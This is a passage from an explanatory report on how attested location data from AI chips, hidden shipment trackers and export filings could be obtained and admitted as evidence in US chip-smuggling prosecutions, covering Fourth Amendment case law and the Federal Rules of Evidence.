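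The type of goods also matters. In *Freed*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that nobody would be surprised to learn that owning hand grenades is not an innocent act. Businesses buy and ship servers every day, so a court may be less willing to convict someone who did not know about the form. Evidence of concealment could partly overcome that reluctance. The judges in Flores's case treated the false-bottomed trunks as a sign that he knew his conduct was wrong, and a prosecutor could make the same argument about Nvidia servers labelled as adapters.

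A failure to report a resale would be harder to prove than a failure to declare an export. Customs officers can see a crate leave the country, but a sale between two companies in Kuala Lumpur may leave only a private invoice. Prosecutors would have to show that the chips were sold, by whom and when. Location data could reveal that the chips had moved to Shenzhen, but it would not reveal a sale if the new owner left them in the same rack.

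## What does an attested location record show, and what does it leave unproved?

An attested location record can show that a particular chip answered a known server at a certain time from within a certain distance of it. If that distance is short enough, the record also shows where the chip was not, which may be more useful in a smuggling case. It doesn't show who owned the chip or how it got there.

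### How a location check works

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned and undated technical proposal, describes the process in detail. In outline, a check has five steps:

1. The landmark server puts a new random number in each challenge, so a copy of an old reply would contain the wrong number.
2. The chip signs its reply. AI chips usually can't manage a network connection themselves, so the main processor in the same machine passes the messages along, but it cannot produce the signature.
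3. The server times the round trip. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result because network traffic can only slow a reply down.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Other servers may do the same, which narrows the area where the chip could be.
5. The system stores the chip's identity, the time of the check, the delay, the server's position and the result.

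An investigator who has all of these details can repeat the calculation instead of having to trust whoever marked the location on a map.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

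maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and the chip answers a server in Singapore in 12 milliseconds. If the signal travelled through optical fibre, the chip must be within 1,200 km of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be only 1,800 km.

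If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the limit grows to 6,000 km, which includes Shenzhen and most of the rest of China. But it still includes Kuala Lumpur, where the chip may have a slow connection. Some internet providers send domestic traffic through another country, and any time the chip spends producing its signature also counts towards the total.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a quick reply proves that a chip is near the server, but no reply time can prove that it is far away.

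Many proposed systems would draw a smaller circle than physics alone allows. Their servers time messages to one another over known distances, then fit a curve that relates delay to distance. The unsigned proposal suggests a curve that covers about 95 per cent of those measurements, which gives a more useful estimate but leaves about one in twenty outside it. A prosecutor would need to know which kind of circle a witness was describing, since the error rate could affect whether the court admits the testimony.

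### Confirming a site or proving a destination

The method is better at confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is than at proving that it is in China. An honest owner in Kuala Lumpur wants the chip to reply quickly, and a server in Singapore is close enough for a quick reply to be evidence that the chip is nearby. If the chip is in Shenzhen instead, the same server gets a slow reply, which proves almost nothing about where the chip is.

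A server near the suspected destination can show that a chip is in that area. If a chip declared to be at a site in Malaysia responds to a server in Hong Kong in one millisecond, it is within 100 km of that server, which proves that it is not at the declared site. The area within 100 km covers Hong Kong, Macau and Shenzhen, and the US restricts exports of advanced chips to all three.

In theory, servers outside China could together prove the same thing. A chip that responded to a server in Hanoi in 9 milliseconds and one in Taipei in 8.5 would have to be within 900 km of Hanoi and 850 km of Taipei. Those areas overlap only in a narrow strip of southern China, around Shenzhen, and the sea beside it. But the responses would arrive that fast only if the cables ran almost straight.

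Timing can also fail to detect moves over short distances. Johor is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a chip could move from one to the other without any clear change in how long its replies take. The move would be a reexport and might need a licence, but prosecutors would need a delivery record or a witness to prove it happened.

### What researchers have found about accuracy and cost

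Estimates of accuracy vary widely because accuracy depends on the network and on how close the servers are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. (The unsigned proposal has the same title.) *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* placed one chip within 79 km in a region with many servers, but another only within 298 km because the nearest reliable server was further away. That experiment identified the chips by their physical characteristics instead of a built-in key, so it is evidence about the timing but not the signatures.

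*BFT-PoLoc* (2024) tested a location service with a particular focus on the United States and found locations to within 100 km across a large part of the area. The unsigned proposal cites similar accuracy in Europe with 80 servers. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but the results come from places with dense, well-connected networks. The error may differ in Johor or Jakarta and would need to be measured there.

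A prototype has shown that the basic exchange works on Nvidia's H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it used servers from Google's cloud service. Neither source gives an accuracy figure, so a prosecutor could cite the prototype to prove that an H100 can take part in such a check, but not to prove how precisely the check locates the chip.

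The servers would probably cost more than the firmware. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' firmware would cost under $1 million, and that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure, which assumes 500 servers at about $25,000 each, is less than a quarter of the price of Hsu's second order from Lenovo. The 2024 IAPS study gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years, presumably with a much smaller network.

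*Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, is more cautious. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in September 2026. The paper compares ping-based checks with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory tools. It concludes that central ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible approach. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

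CSET expects location checks to help mainly by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. A lead only has to justify sending an inspector, a much lower standard than convincing a jury. CSET also recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That independence would also help in court, because a chip company might prefer not to discover that its customers are smugglers. People can deceive these systems, so the operator would also have to explain what it does to prevent that.

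### What Nvidia's software records

Nvidia now offers software that reports where its chips are. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had built a location feature, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). An Nvidia official said the feature would locate chips using the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based location services.

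Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is now generally available, free to companies that own, operate or rent Nvidia data-centre chips. The customer installs a program that sends information about each machine to Nvidia, and the service checks every day that the chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration.

These checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software can monitor older chips but does not attest them, so it would not have produced attested records for the H100 and H200 chips in Hsu's case or the A100 chips that agents found in New Jersey. The B300 chips in the Taiwanese case are Blackwell models, so the software could have attested them if someone had installed it.

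NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, a guide for programmers, lists the fields the service can supply for each machine. They include a city, country, latitude and longitude, the machine's public internet address, and the chips' serial numbers. Other fields show whether the reply to a challenge contained the right number and whether the signature was valid. No field gives the round-trip time, the server that measured it or the margin of error.

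Someone with only this record could not repeat the distance calculation or tell whether the coordinates came from timing or from an IP address lookup. The chip signs information about its own configuration, and Nvidia can sign the finished inventory report. Nvidia's signature helps show that nobody has altered the report since it was signed, but not that the coordinates are right. Judging by the published fields, the software doesn't yet produce fully attested location data, because none of those fields ties the chip's signature to a measured location.

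Each record can also contain a "compute zone", which groups machines by site. NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that the customer's program supplies this label. A zone called "Johor" is therefore the customer's declaration, even though it appears beside data from the hardware. If the coordinates were in Guangdong, the mismatch could be a sign of concealment, or an engineer might just have copied the settings from another site.

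Nvidia may be able to do more than its documents describe. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *NVIDIA*, reports Representative Bill Foster's statement that the company told him privately it can locate its AI chips. Nvidia has said publicly that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology. Both statements could be true if Nvidia locates the chips through software that customers choose to install.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. That could produce records from companies that want Nvidia's approval, but smugglers who don't seek it have no reason to join.

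### From the chip to the defendant

To use a location record against a person, prosecutors have to connect the signing key to the chip, the chip to a place, the place to whoever held the chip, that holder to the defendant, and the defendant to knowledge of the crime. The record mainly supports the first two connections.

| Connection | What the location record adds | What else prosecutors need |
|---|---|---|
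| Key to chip | Strong evidence that one particular chip signed the reply | Factory and sales records showing that it is the chip in the case |
| Chip to place | A maximum distance from each server | Proof of where the servers were and that their clocks worked |
| Place to holder | At most an internet address or a customer account | A lease, the internet provider's records or an inspection |
| Holder to defendant | Nothing | Company records, payments or a witness |
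| Defendant to knowledge | Usually nothing | Messages, false filings or warnings that the defendant received |

The signature is much better evidence of a chip's identity than a label is. Someone can put a real serial number on a fake, as in the Super Micro case, but signing a challenge requires the chip's private key. That key is on the chip itself and is difficult to remove, according to the hardware security specialist James Petrie in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

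Prosecutors still have to match the key to a sale. The invoice will probably list serial numbers, so they need Nvidia's records to show which key belongs to which serial number. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes also mention an early software fault that gave some GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers. Nvidia fixed it, but a defence lawyer would want to know whether the log in evidence predates the fix.

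Two replies from different places can prove that a chip left the country within a certain period. If a chip answers from Texas on 3 March and from Hong Kong on 20 March, it must have left the United States between those dates. The Hong Kong reply would not by itself show when the chip left or whether it had ever been in Texas. Investigators can also search that short period for flights, bills of lading and payments. The two replies still don't show who sent the chip. It could have been the owner, a dishonest freight forwarder or a thief.

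Linking the location to a holder is harder because even a circle with a 100 km radius can contain many data centres. An internet address narrows the search, but it may lead to a hosting company that rents space to dozens of customers. The company whose account appears in Nvidia's system may be only the operator, since the listed fields do not include a legal owner.

A location record could help to prove knowledge if the defendant saw it. Suppose a manager opened a dashboard that showed the company's chips in Guangdong, and the next day signed a statement that they were all in Malaysia. If prosecutors could show that the manager had looked at the dashboard, the record and the statement together would be powerful evidence of a lie. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a delivery log for alerts, which might similarly show that the software had warned someone about a fault, but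 that person might have been an engineer who never told the person who signed the statement.

### When a chip doesn't answer

A chip can stop reporting when it is in China, but also when it is in storage or under repair. A firewall or network setting can also block the connection from a chip that is switched on and working, and NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* guide tells customers to check for this.

How much a chip's silence proves also depends on how many chips go silent for innocent reasons. Suppose that smugglers divert 100 out of 10,000 exported chips, and that all 100 stop responding. If 2 per cent of the other 9,900 are also silent for ordinary reasons, there will be 298 silent chips, and only about a third of them will have been diverted. A list of those chips would be very useful to an inspector, but silence alone would leave a reasonable doubt about every chip on it.

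Chips that stop responding are more suspicious when the owner's explanation doesn't fit. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. A company that says 200 of its 1,000 chips broke down in a year would need to explain why its failure rate was so much higher. A company that reports its chips as busy in Johor would also need to explain why none of them has responded for months. A network fault could stop the responses, but the company should then have electricity bills and work logs showing that the machines were running.

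A location record may not show exactly when a machine stopped reporting. In one part of Nvidia's software, the "last seen" time for a disconnected machine is when the service first noticed that it was offline, which may be later than its last message. The software also keeps data for only 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, while exporters must generally keep their export records for five years. If investigators discover a diversion late, the location data may be gone even though the export records remain.

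Chips in transit have no power, so they can't respond to location checks. This gap is serious because, as Transformer reports, investigations have found that smuggling typically happens at this stage, on established trade routes. A batch could leave Texas for Malaysia, change hands in a warehouse and reach Shenzhen without responding once. If the new owner never connects the chips to a landmark server, the only sign will be that they never started responding from Malaysia. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that location tracking doesn't match how chips are built, deployed and moved.

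That objection is strongest for chips in boxes and weaker for chips in working data centres, which might respond every day. For a chip that doesn't respond, investigators need a method that doesn't depend on a network. Avellar and Grunewald propose one in which BIS selects chips by serial number and requires the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. If a selected chip arrived in Kuala Lumpur on time and passed an identity check there, its failure to respond would probably have an innocent explanation. If it didn't arrive, BIS could send an inspector to look for it.

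## May investigators lawfully obtain a chip's location data?

Investigators can usually obtain a chip's location data lawfully, and for some kinds of data they may not need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and investigators looking for evidence of a crime generally need a judge's warrant. But the Supreme Court's rulings on location data mostly protect people's movements, and the location of a server in a rack reveals little about where people go. The rules for chips have to come from cases about beepers, cars and phones.

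### Trackers in chip shipments

US authorities already track some AI chips with separate devices hidden in the shipments. Reuters revealed the practice in August 2025 in a report that Maritime Professional reprinted as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). The report's sources described trackers in selected shipments that investigators thought were likely to end up in China. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. BIS is typically involved, sometimes with the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations.

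Dell said it knew of no US government programme to put trackers in AI chip shipments. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Both statements could be true if agents or shippers add the devices later.

A tracker has its own battery, so it can report from a sealed box in transit, when the chip has no power. But it shows only its own location, and smugglers can remove it. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspect servers for trackers. In the ALX Solutions case in California, someone messaged one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker on a shipment of servers. That message may help prosecutors show what he knew, even if the shipment had no tracker.

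Reuters couldn't establish how often agents use trackers, and no published chip case is known to rely on their data. One source said that agents sometimes install a tracker with only administrative approval and sometimes get a warrant, which makes the data easier to use in a criminal case. Customs officers had a warrant when they intercepted a Hughes Aircraft crate at a Houston airport in 1985 and put a tracker in it.

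### When a hidden tracker is a search

In *Knotts* (1983), officers got the seller's consent to hide a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, in a container of chloroform that a suspect then bought. They followed the container from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search because anyone could have watched the car carrying it on public roads.

*Karo* (1984) concerned a beeper in a can of ether that an informant was selling to suspected drug dealers. According to the Federalist Society's summary, installing the beeper was not a seizure because the informant consented before delivery. But monitoring it inside a private house without a warrant was a search. The Court did not object to investigators learning that the ether was somewhere in a storage building, but it would have objected if the beeper had identified one renter's locker.

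In *Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks. They had a warrant, but installed the tracker a day late and outside the area the warrant covered. The Court held that physically attaching a device to someone's vehicle to gather information is a search. It distinguished *Karo*, where the buyer had accepted a container with the beeper already inside.

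For a chip shipment, it therefore matters who owned the crate when the tracker went in. If a server maker consents while it still owns the goods, the case resembles *Karo*. If agents open the crate after ownership has passed to the buyer, the case looks more like *Jones*, and they need a warrant or an exception to the warrant rule.

An exception to the warrant requirement lets customs officers search goods at the border. Homeland Security Investigations has argued that the exception also lets officers put GPS trackers on vehicles there without a warrant or any particular suspicion. According to Techdirt's *DHS Investigators Argue The Border Warrant Exception Covers Searches*, the agency told a court that its policy sets no time limit for tracking aircraft and commercial vehicles. A judge need not accept the agency's argument for a server that agents are still tracking weeks later.

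Border searches can also turn up location records that a company already has. In the Huawei case, agents twice stopped an employee at a Dallas airport, seized company laptops and copied their contents without a warrant. Law360's *Rethinking Corporate Travel Rules After Device Search Cases* (2026) reports that the trial court upheld the seizures and the copying under the border exception. Investigators could obtain an inventory of servers and their locations in the same way if it were stored on such a laptop.

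### From phone records to chip logs

A company would normally hold attested location data. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that the Fourth Amendment does not protect records people voluntarily share with a bank or telephone company. In *Carpenter* (2018), it declined to extend that rule to seven days of cell tower location records, because a phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes and is hard to live without.

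The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had shared it with Google. The Court rejected both arguments on 29 June, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

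Prosecutors could not defend a warrantless request for chip logs merely by showing that the data is crude. Google's records placed a phone within about 20 metres about every two minutes, while a chip check might place a server within 100 km once a day. But the majority wrote that Fourth Amendment protection, where it applies, doesn't depend on how much information the government gets.

Investigators have a better argument, which is that the data shows the movements of a server, not a person. The Court protected phone records because they show visits to homes, doctors and political meetings. A server doesn't go to those places with its owner, and a business that installs monitoring software has chosen to have its location recorded, which few people do with their phones. The older rule for bank records therefore probably still applies, which would let a grand jury or BIS demand the logs by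 subpoena, without a warrant.

A company could reply that the logs are its own business records, which the chipmaker merely stores. The majority in *Chatrie* thought it mattered that Google's users consult their location history as a kind of journal, and customers similarly use Nvidia's monitoring service to manage their machines. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, would ask whether the records are a person's "papers" or "effects", regardless of what they reveal about the person's movements. His approach might suit a data centre better than the majority's.

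*Chatrie* also gives defendants a new argument about trackers. The majority described *Knotts* as a decision about rudimentary technology and wrote, "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds". Agents can't know in advance whether a crate will go to a warehouse or to a reseller's flat, so it would be safer to get a warrant from the start. Federal rules allow a judge to authorise a tracker for up to 45 days and to extend that period.

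BIS might prefer to ask for every chip that replied from near Hong Kong last month. Like the request in *Chatrie*, this would start with a place instead of a suspect. Justice Jackson criticised the *Chatrie* warrant because it let officers choose which phones to examine more closely. If a judge required a warrant for the chip logs, BIS could avoid that criticism by setting the selection criteria beforehand, for example by asking only for chips whose reply times rule out their declared addresses.

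The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may require more of investigators than the Constitution does. It bars companies that offer the public online storage or processing from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, with exceptions such as customer consent. To compel disclosure of most records beyond basic account details, investigators need a court order based on specific facts. It is unclear whether chip-monitoring software is a service the Act covers. If it is, Nvidia could not voluntarily give its logs to BIS unless an exception applied, and a subpoena would not be enough to obtain them.

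### When a company collects data for the government

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private companies acting on their own. If Nvidia checked its logs to enforce its sales terms and found a chip in Shenzhen, the check would not be a government search. It could be one if officials had asked Nvidia to look.

A private company's search can count as a government search if the government encourages it. In *Skinner* (1989), federal rules required railways to run some drug and alcohol tests on staff and allowed them to run others. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing and showed that officials wanted the results. It upheld the tests as reasonable.

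Nvidia's trade association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia was more positive in private talks with Representative Bill Foster. Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A defence lawyer might cite such talks as government encouragement, though discussing whether a bill is workable is very different from asking a company to search its customers' data.

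If Congress made chipmakers collect the data, a court would probably treat the collection as government action, but that would not make it unlawful. A federal law required banks to keep the records at issue in the 1976 case *Miller*, and the customer still had no Fourth Amendment protection.

Two federal appeals courts have reached different results on compulsory tracking. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit upheld a rule that made most long-distance truckers use electronic logs, which automatically record a vehicle's location. The court relied on a Fourth Amendment exception for heavily regulated industries. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, struck down a Commerce Department rule that required charter fishing boats to carry GPS trackers. The judges found that Congress had not authorised the rule and that the department had not properly answered Fourth Amendment objections.

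The Chip Security Act would avoid the first of those defects because it names location checks as an option. It is less certain that chip exporting counts as a heavily regulated industry. The Supreme Court has recognised only four (alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards), and gun dealing is the closest to selling controlled chips. In the same 2015 decision, about hotel guest registers, the Court held that a business must normally have a chance to challenge a demand for records before facing a penalty for refusing. A law that gave BIS instant access to a chipmaker's logs without that chance would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

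### Who can object?

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a defendant can't have evidence excluded merely because agents violated someone else's privacy. A Texas exporter who has sold his servers would struggle to challenge a search of the buyer's location logs, even if those logs were the main evidence against him.

A foreign buyer may have no Fourth Amendment rights to assert. In *Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), US agents had searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to the search, even though he was in custody in the United States at the time. A Malaysian company with servers in Johor is in a similar position. It could argue that the search took place in the United States if the chipmaker stored the logs there, but this argument is untested for chip data.

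Even a successful objection might not keep the data out of a trial. Courts can admit evidence from a defective warrant if officers reasonably relied on it, and the trial judge in *Chatrie* did so after finding that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment. Courts have often declined to exclude such evidence from civil agency proceedings, so BIS might be able to use the data in a penalty case even if prosecutors could not use it at trial.

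### Consent in a contract or licence

A chipmaker can avoid much of this uncertainty by getting the buyer's consent in the sales contract. A customer who agrees to share "diagnostic data" has not clearly agreed to let BIS see where its servers are, so a better clause would state that the data includes location, which agencies may receive it and how long the seller will keep it.

BIS could also make consent to location checks a condition of an export licence. Data Center Validated End Users already accept on-site reviews in return for easier access to chips. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. A licence condition could therefore require unannounced visits too. Companies have no general right to buy controlled chips, and a condition that helps BIS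 find diverted ones is closely tied to the licence's purpose, which would weaken any claim that a company had no real choice but to consent.

Consent binds only people who give it themselves or through a representative. In the Huawei case, the court held that the employee at the airport had apparent authority to consent to the searches of his employer's laptops. But a buyer in Shenzhen who gets servers from a dishonest reseller has not signed anything. US agents could still collect data from those servers if the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the buyer, but they could not claim that he had consented.

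### Foreign laws that block access

A US court can order an American company to produce logs that it controls, even if it stores them abroad. Getting records from a foreign data centre is slower. Investigators may have to ask the host country's government for help under a treaty, unless the operator has already agreed to provide the records.

China is the hardest case. Its Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official permission. China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The Chinese government could also forbid location checks on chips. The US Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that collecting Google's Location History is illegal in China.

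This creates a problem for the landmark servers that would be most useful to prosecutors. A server in Hong Kong could prove that a chip was nearby, but local authorities could seize it or order the operator to shut it down. Sending each result to the United States immediately would protect the earlier records, but not the staff who run the server. Privacy laws elsewhere are less of an obstacle because they generally protect information about identifiable people, not the location of a company's equipment.

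US judges can order a company to disclose records even when a foreign law forbids it. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions violations. Such fines work on a bank that needs access to dollars, but they would have little effect on a data centre in Guangdong with no business in the United States.

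### Filings the government already holds

Export filings raise few of these questions, because the exporter or its forwarder has already sent them to the government. In the Houston case, BIS agents could look up the "adapter" declarations. They then visited the shipping company's offices on 16 May 2025, where employees told them someone in Hong Kong was directing the shipments, as Fox described.

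End-user statements and invoices take a little more work to obtain, since a supplier usually keeps them. The export regulations require exporters to keep many of these records and produce them when BIS asks, and a grand jury can subpoena the rest. But papers held abroad are harder to get. A resale invoice in a Shenzhen office, for example, is at least as hard to obtain as a server's location log, and the same Chinese law can block both.

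## How would each kind of record be admitted in court?

Prosecutors usually offer a false filing as the defendant's own words and a location log as the output of a machine. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, they have to authenticate either record and show that the rule against hearsay doesn't exclude it. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The Sixth Amendment also gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him, which lets him cross-examine anyone whose "testimonial" statements the government uses, meaning broadly those made to prove a fact in a prosecution.

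For location data from AI chips, the closest decisions concern GPS devices, a satellite map and drug laboratories.

### The filing as the defendant's own words

Suppose a Texas exporter named a data centre in Johor on a shipment declaration, but prosecutors say the servers were always meant for Shenzhen. The stated destination isn't hearsay, because prosecutors offer it to show that the exporter said it, not that it was true. They use other evidence to show that it was false.

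Prosecutors may also want to rely on the true parts of the form, such as the number of servers. Rule 801(d)(2) lets them do so by excluding an opposing party's own statements from the definition of hearsay. It also covers statements that the party authorised, statements by employees about their work, and statements that co-conspirators made to advance the conspiracy. If a freight forwarder filed the declaration with the exporter's written authority, prosecutors can treat it as the exporter's statement. But a broker's claim to speak for the exporter isn't enough without other evidence of the broker's authority, such as a contract or the exporter's reply to the broker.

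Prosecutors can't use one person's guilty plea to prove facts against another defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) describes an 1899 case in which prosecutors used three thieves' convictions to prove that the property another man had received was stolen, and the Court held that this violated his right to confront witnesses. By the same reasoning, prosecutors could not use Sun's guilty plea to prove to Liaw's jury that the Super Micro servers went to China. They would have to call Sun to testify.

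### Who submitted it?

A name on a form doesn't prove that the named person sent it. To authenticate the filing as the defendant's, prosecutors could use the account that submitted it, the forwarder's testimony, or an email giving the forwarder the same false address. They need only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the filing was the defendant's.

The evidence may connect a filing to a company but not to a particular person. If ten employees shared the login used to submit it, the judge would probably admit the filing against the company. Prosecutors would need more to attribute it to the company's director, such as a message in which he told a clerk what to enter. If his typed name were the only link, the judge could refuse to admit the filing as his statement.

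### Certified copies and business records

Prosecutors can usually prove what the government's files contain without calling a witness. Under Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a copy of a public record needs no further proof of authenticity if an official signs a certificate that it is correct. The official can't use that certificate to explain what the record means.

Prosecutors also need to produce the record instead of having an agent describe it. In a 2016 Tenth Circuit case, an agent told the jury that a bank had federal deposit insurance, which he knew from reading its certificate. The government conceded on appeal that admitting this testimony was a hearsay error. The best-evidence rule also normally excludes testimony about a document's contents when the document is available. For a computer log, an accurate printout counts as an original.

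A certified shipment declaration proves that the filing system received it, but not that its contents are true. The hearsay exception for public records covers an office's own activities, so prosecutors need a separate basis, such as Rule 801(d)(2), to use what the exporter entered. In criminal cases, the exception also excludes what law enforcement officers observed. If a BIS agent visited the Johor address and found an empty room, prosecutors would have to call the agent to testify instead of giving the jury the agent's report.

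Invoices, packing lists and bills of lading fall under a hearsay exception in Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It applies if someone with knowledge made the record at about the time of the event, and the business regularly made and kept such records. The company's records custodian can certify these facts instead of testifying. The judge can still exclude the record, but the current rule, as reproduced in Carolina Academic Press' *Weissenberger's Federal Evidence* (2021), requires the objecting party, here the defence, to show that the record's source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

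That objection could matter in a smuggling case, because the same company may have forged some of its invoices. A forged invoice is still admissible as evidence of the deception, but prosecutors who want to rely on the serial numbers in another invoice may have to explain why that invoice is genuine.

The exception also doesn't cover records that a business makes mainly for a court case. In *Melendez-Diaz*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier decision holding that a railway's accident report was not an ordinary business record, even though the railway regularly wrote such reports. A server maker's normal shipping records should qualify, but a report it wrote for prosecutors about where the servers went probably would not.

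### Proving that no licence existed

The simplest evidence that no licence covered an export is a certificate from a BIS official who searched the licence files and found nothing. Rule 803(10) exempts such certificates from the hearsay rule, but under *Melendez-Diaz*, using them could violate the right to confrontation.

At Luis Melendez-Diaz's trial for cocaine trafficking in Massachusetts, prosecutors used sworn laboratory certificates to prove that the substance was cocaine, without calling the analysts who had signed them. The defence didn't know which tests the analysts had used or whether interpreting the results required any judgment. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the certificates were testimonial and that Melendez-Diaz had a right to cross-examine the analysts.

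The majority compared the certificates to a clerk's statement that a search had found no record. If guilt depends on the record not existing, the clerk is giving evidence against the defendant. *Another Can of Crawford Worms* (Hollinghead Cook, 2010) calls this passage dictum, meaning the Court did not need it to decide the case. It predicted wide effects because prosecutors use certificates of no record whenever a public database would normally show that someone had done something. Its example is a charge of driving without a licence, where a clerk searches the state's files for the driver's name.

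The federal judiciary's evidence rules committee agreed that such certificates were a problem, reasoning in a memo published by U.S. Courts that officials prepare them only to replace live testimony. The judiciary then changed the rule, effective December 2013, as set out in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. A prosecutor who wants to use a certificate must now give written notice at least 14 days before trial, and the defendant has seven days to object. The judge can admit the certificate unless the defendant objects in time, in which case the government must call a witness. The court can change both deadlines.

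The amendment therefore requires at most one extra witness from prosecutors on this point. In a chip case, they may want that witness anyway, because the defence could ask whether the official searched for the forwarder and the parent company or only for the exporter. A search also can't show whether the shipment needed a licence, so prosecutors would need someone to explain the classification and any exceptions. A signed statement that "these servers required a licence" would go well beyond certifying a copy.

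The same rule covers a search of the Automated Export System that finds no shipment declaration. In a civil case before BIS, the defendant has no Sixth Amendment right to confront the official.

### Why machine output usually isn't hearsay

The rule against hearsay applies to statements by people. The leading illustration is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (Kozinski, 2015), a Ninth Circuit opinion about a man whom Border Patrol agents arrested at night near the Mexican border. He was charged with illegally re-entering the United States, and claimed that the agents had crossed into Mexico by mistake. One agent had recorded the position on a handheld GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at those coordinates, north of the border.

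Nobody had testified about how the marker got there. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical marker, so they concluded that the program had placed it automatically. They held that neither the image nor the marker was hearsay. If a person had placed and labelled the marker by hand, it would have been "classic hearsay", like an X someone draws on a treasure map.

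Kozinski treated machine malfunction and tampering as questions of authentication. The party using the evidence must show that the machine is reliable and correctly calibrated, and that people gave it accurate data. The defendant had objected only on hearsay grounds, so the prosecution did not have to show this.

A chip location log can contain both machine output and human statements, so a court might divide it as follows.

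| Entry in the log | Source | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply and round-trip time | The chip and the landmark server | Not hearsay |
| Maximum distance | A program using the measured delay | Not hearsay, but a witness may have to explain the calculation |
| Landmark server's address | An engineer who installed the server | A human statement that needs a witness or a business record |
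| Site label, such as "Johor" | The customer | A human statement that prosecutors can use against that customer |
| "Likely moved to Shenzhen" | An analyst | A human statement, and testimonial if written for a prosecution |

An error in the server's recorded address could undermine the whole calculation. If the database puts a Hong Kong server in Singapore, every circle drawn around that server will be in the wrong place, even if every signature is valid.

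### What courts required for GPS evidence

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate machine evidence by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". In two federal appeals, prosecutors met that standard for GPS data without calling a satellite engineer.

In the case of Carlos Espinal-Almeida, an undercover officer posing as a boat captain took 418 kg of cocaine from a small fishing boat off Puerto Rico in 2008. The Coast Guard later stopped a boat with four men and a Garmin GPS device on board. Defence lawyers argued that a surveillance aircraft had lost the smugglers and followed innocent fishermen. Prosecutors used the GPS's stored track to show that the device had been at the meeting point.

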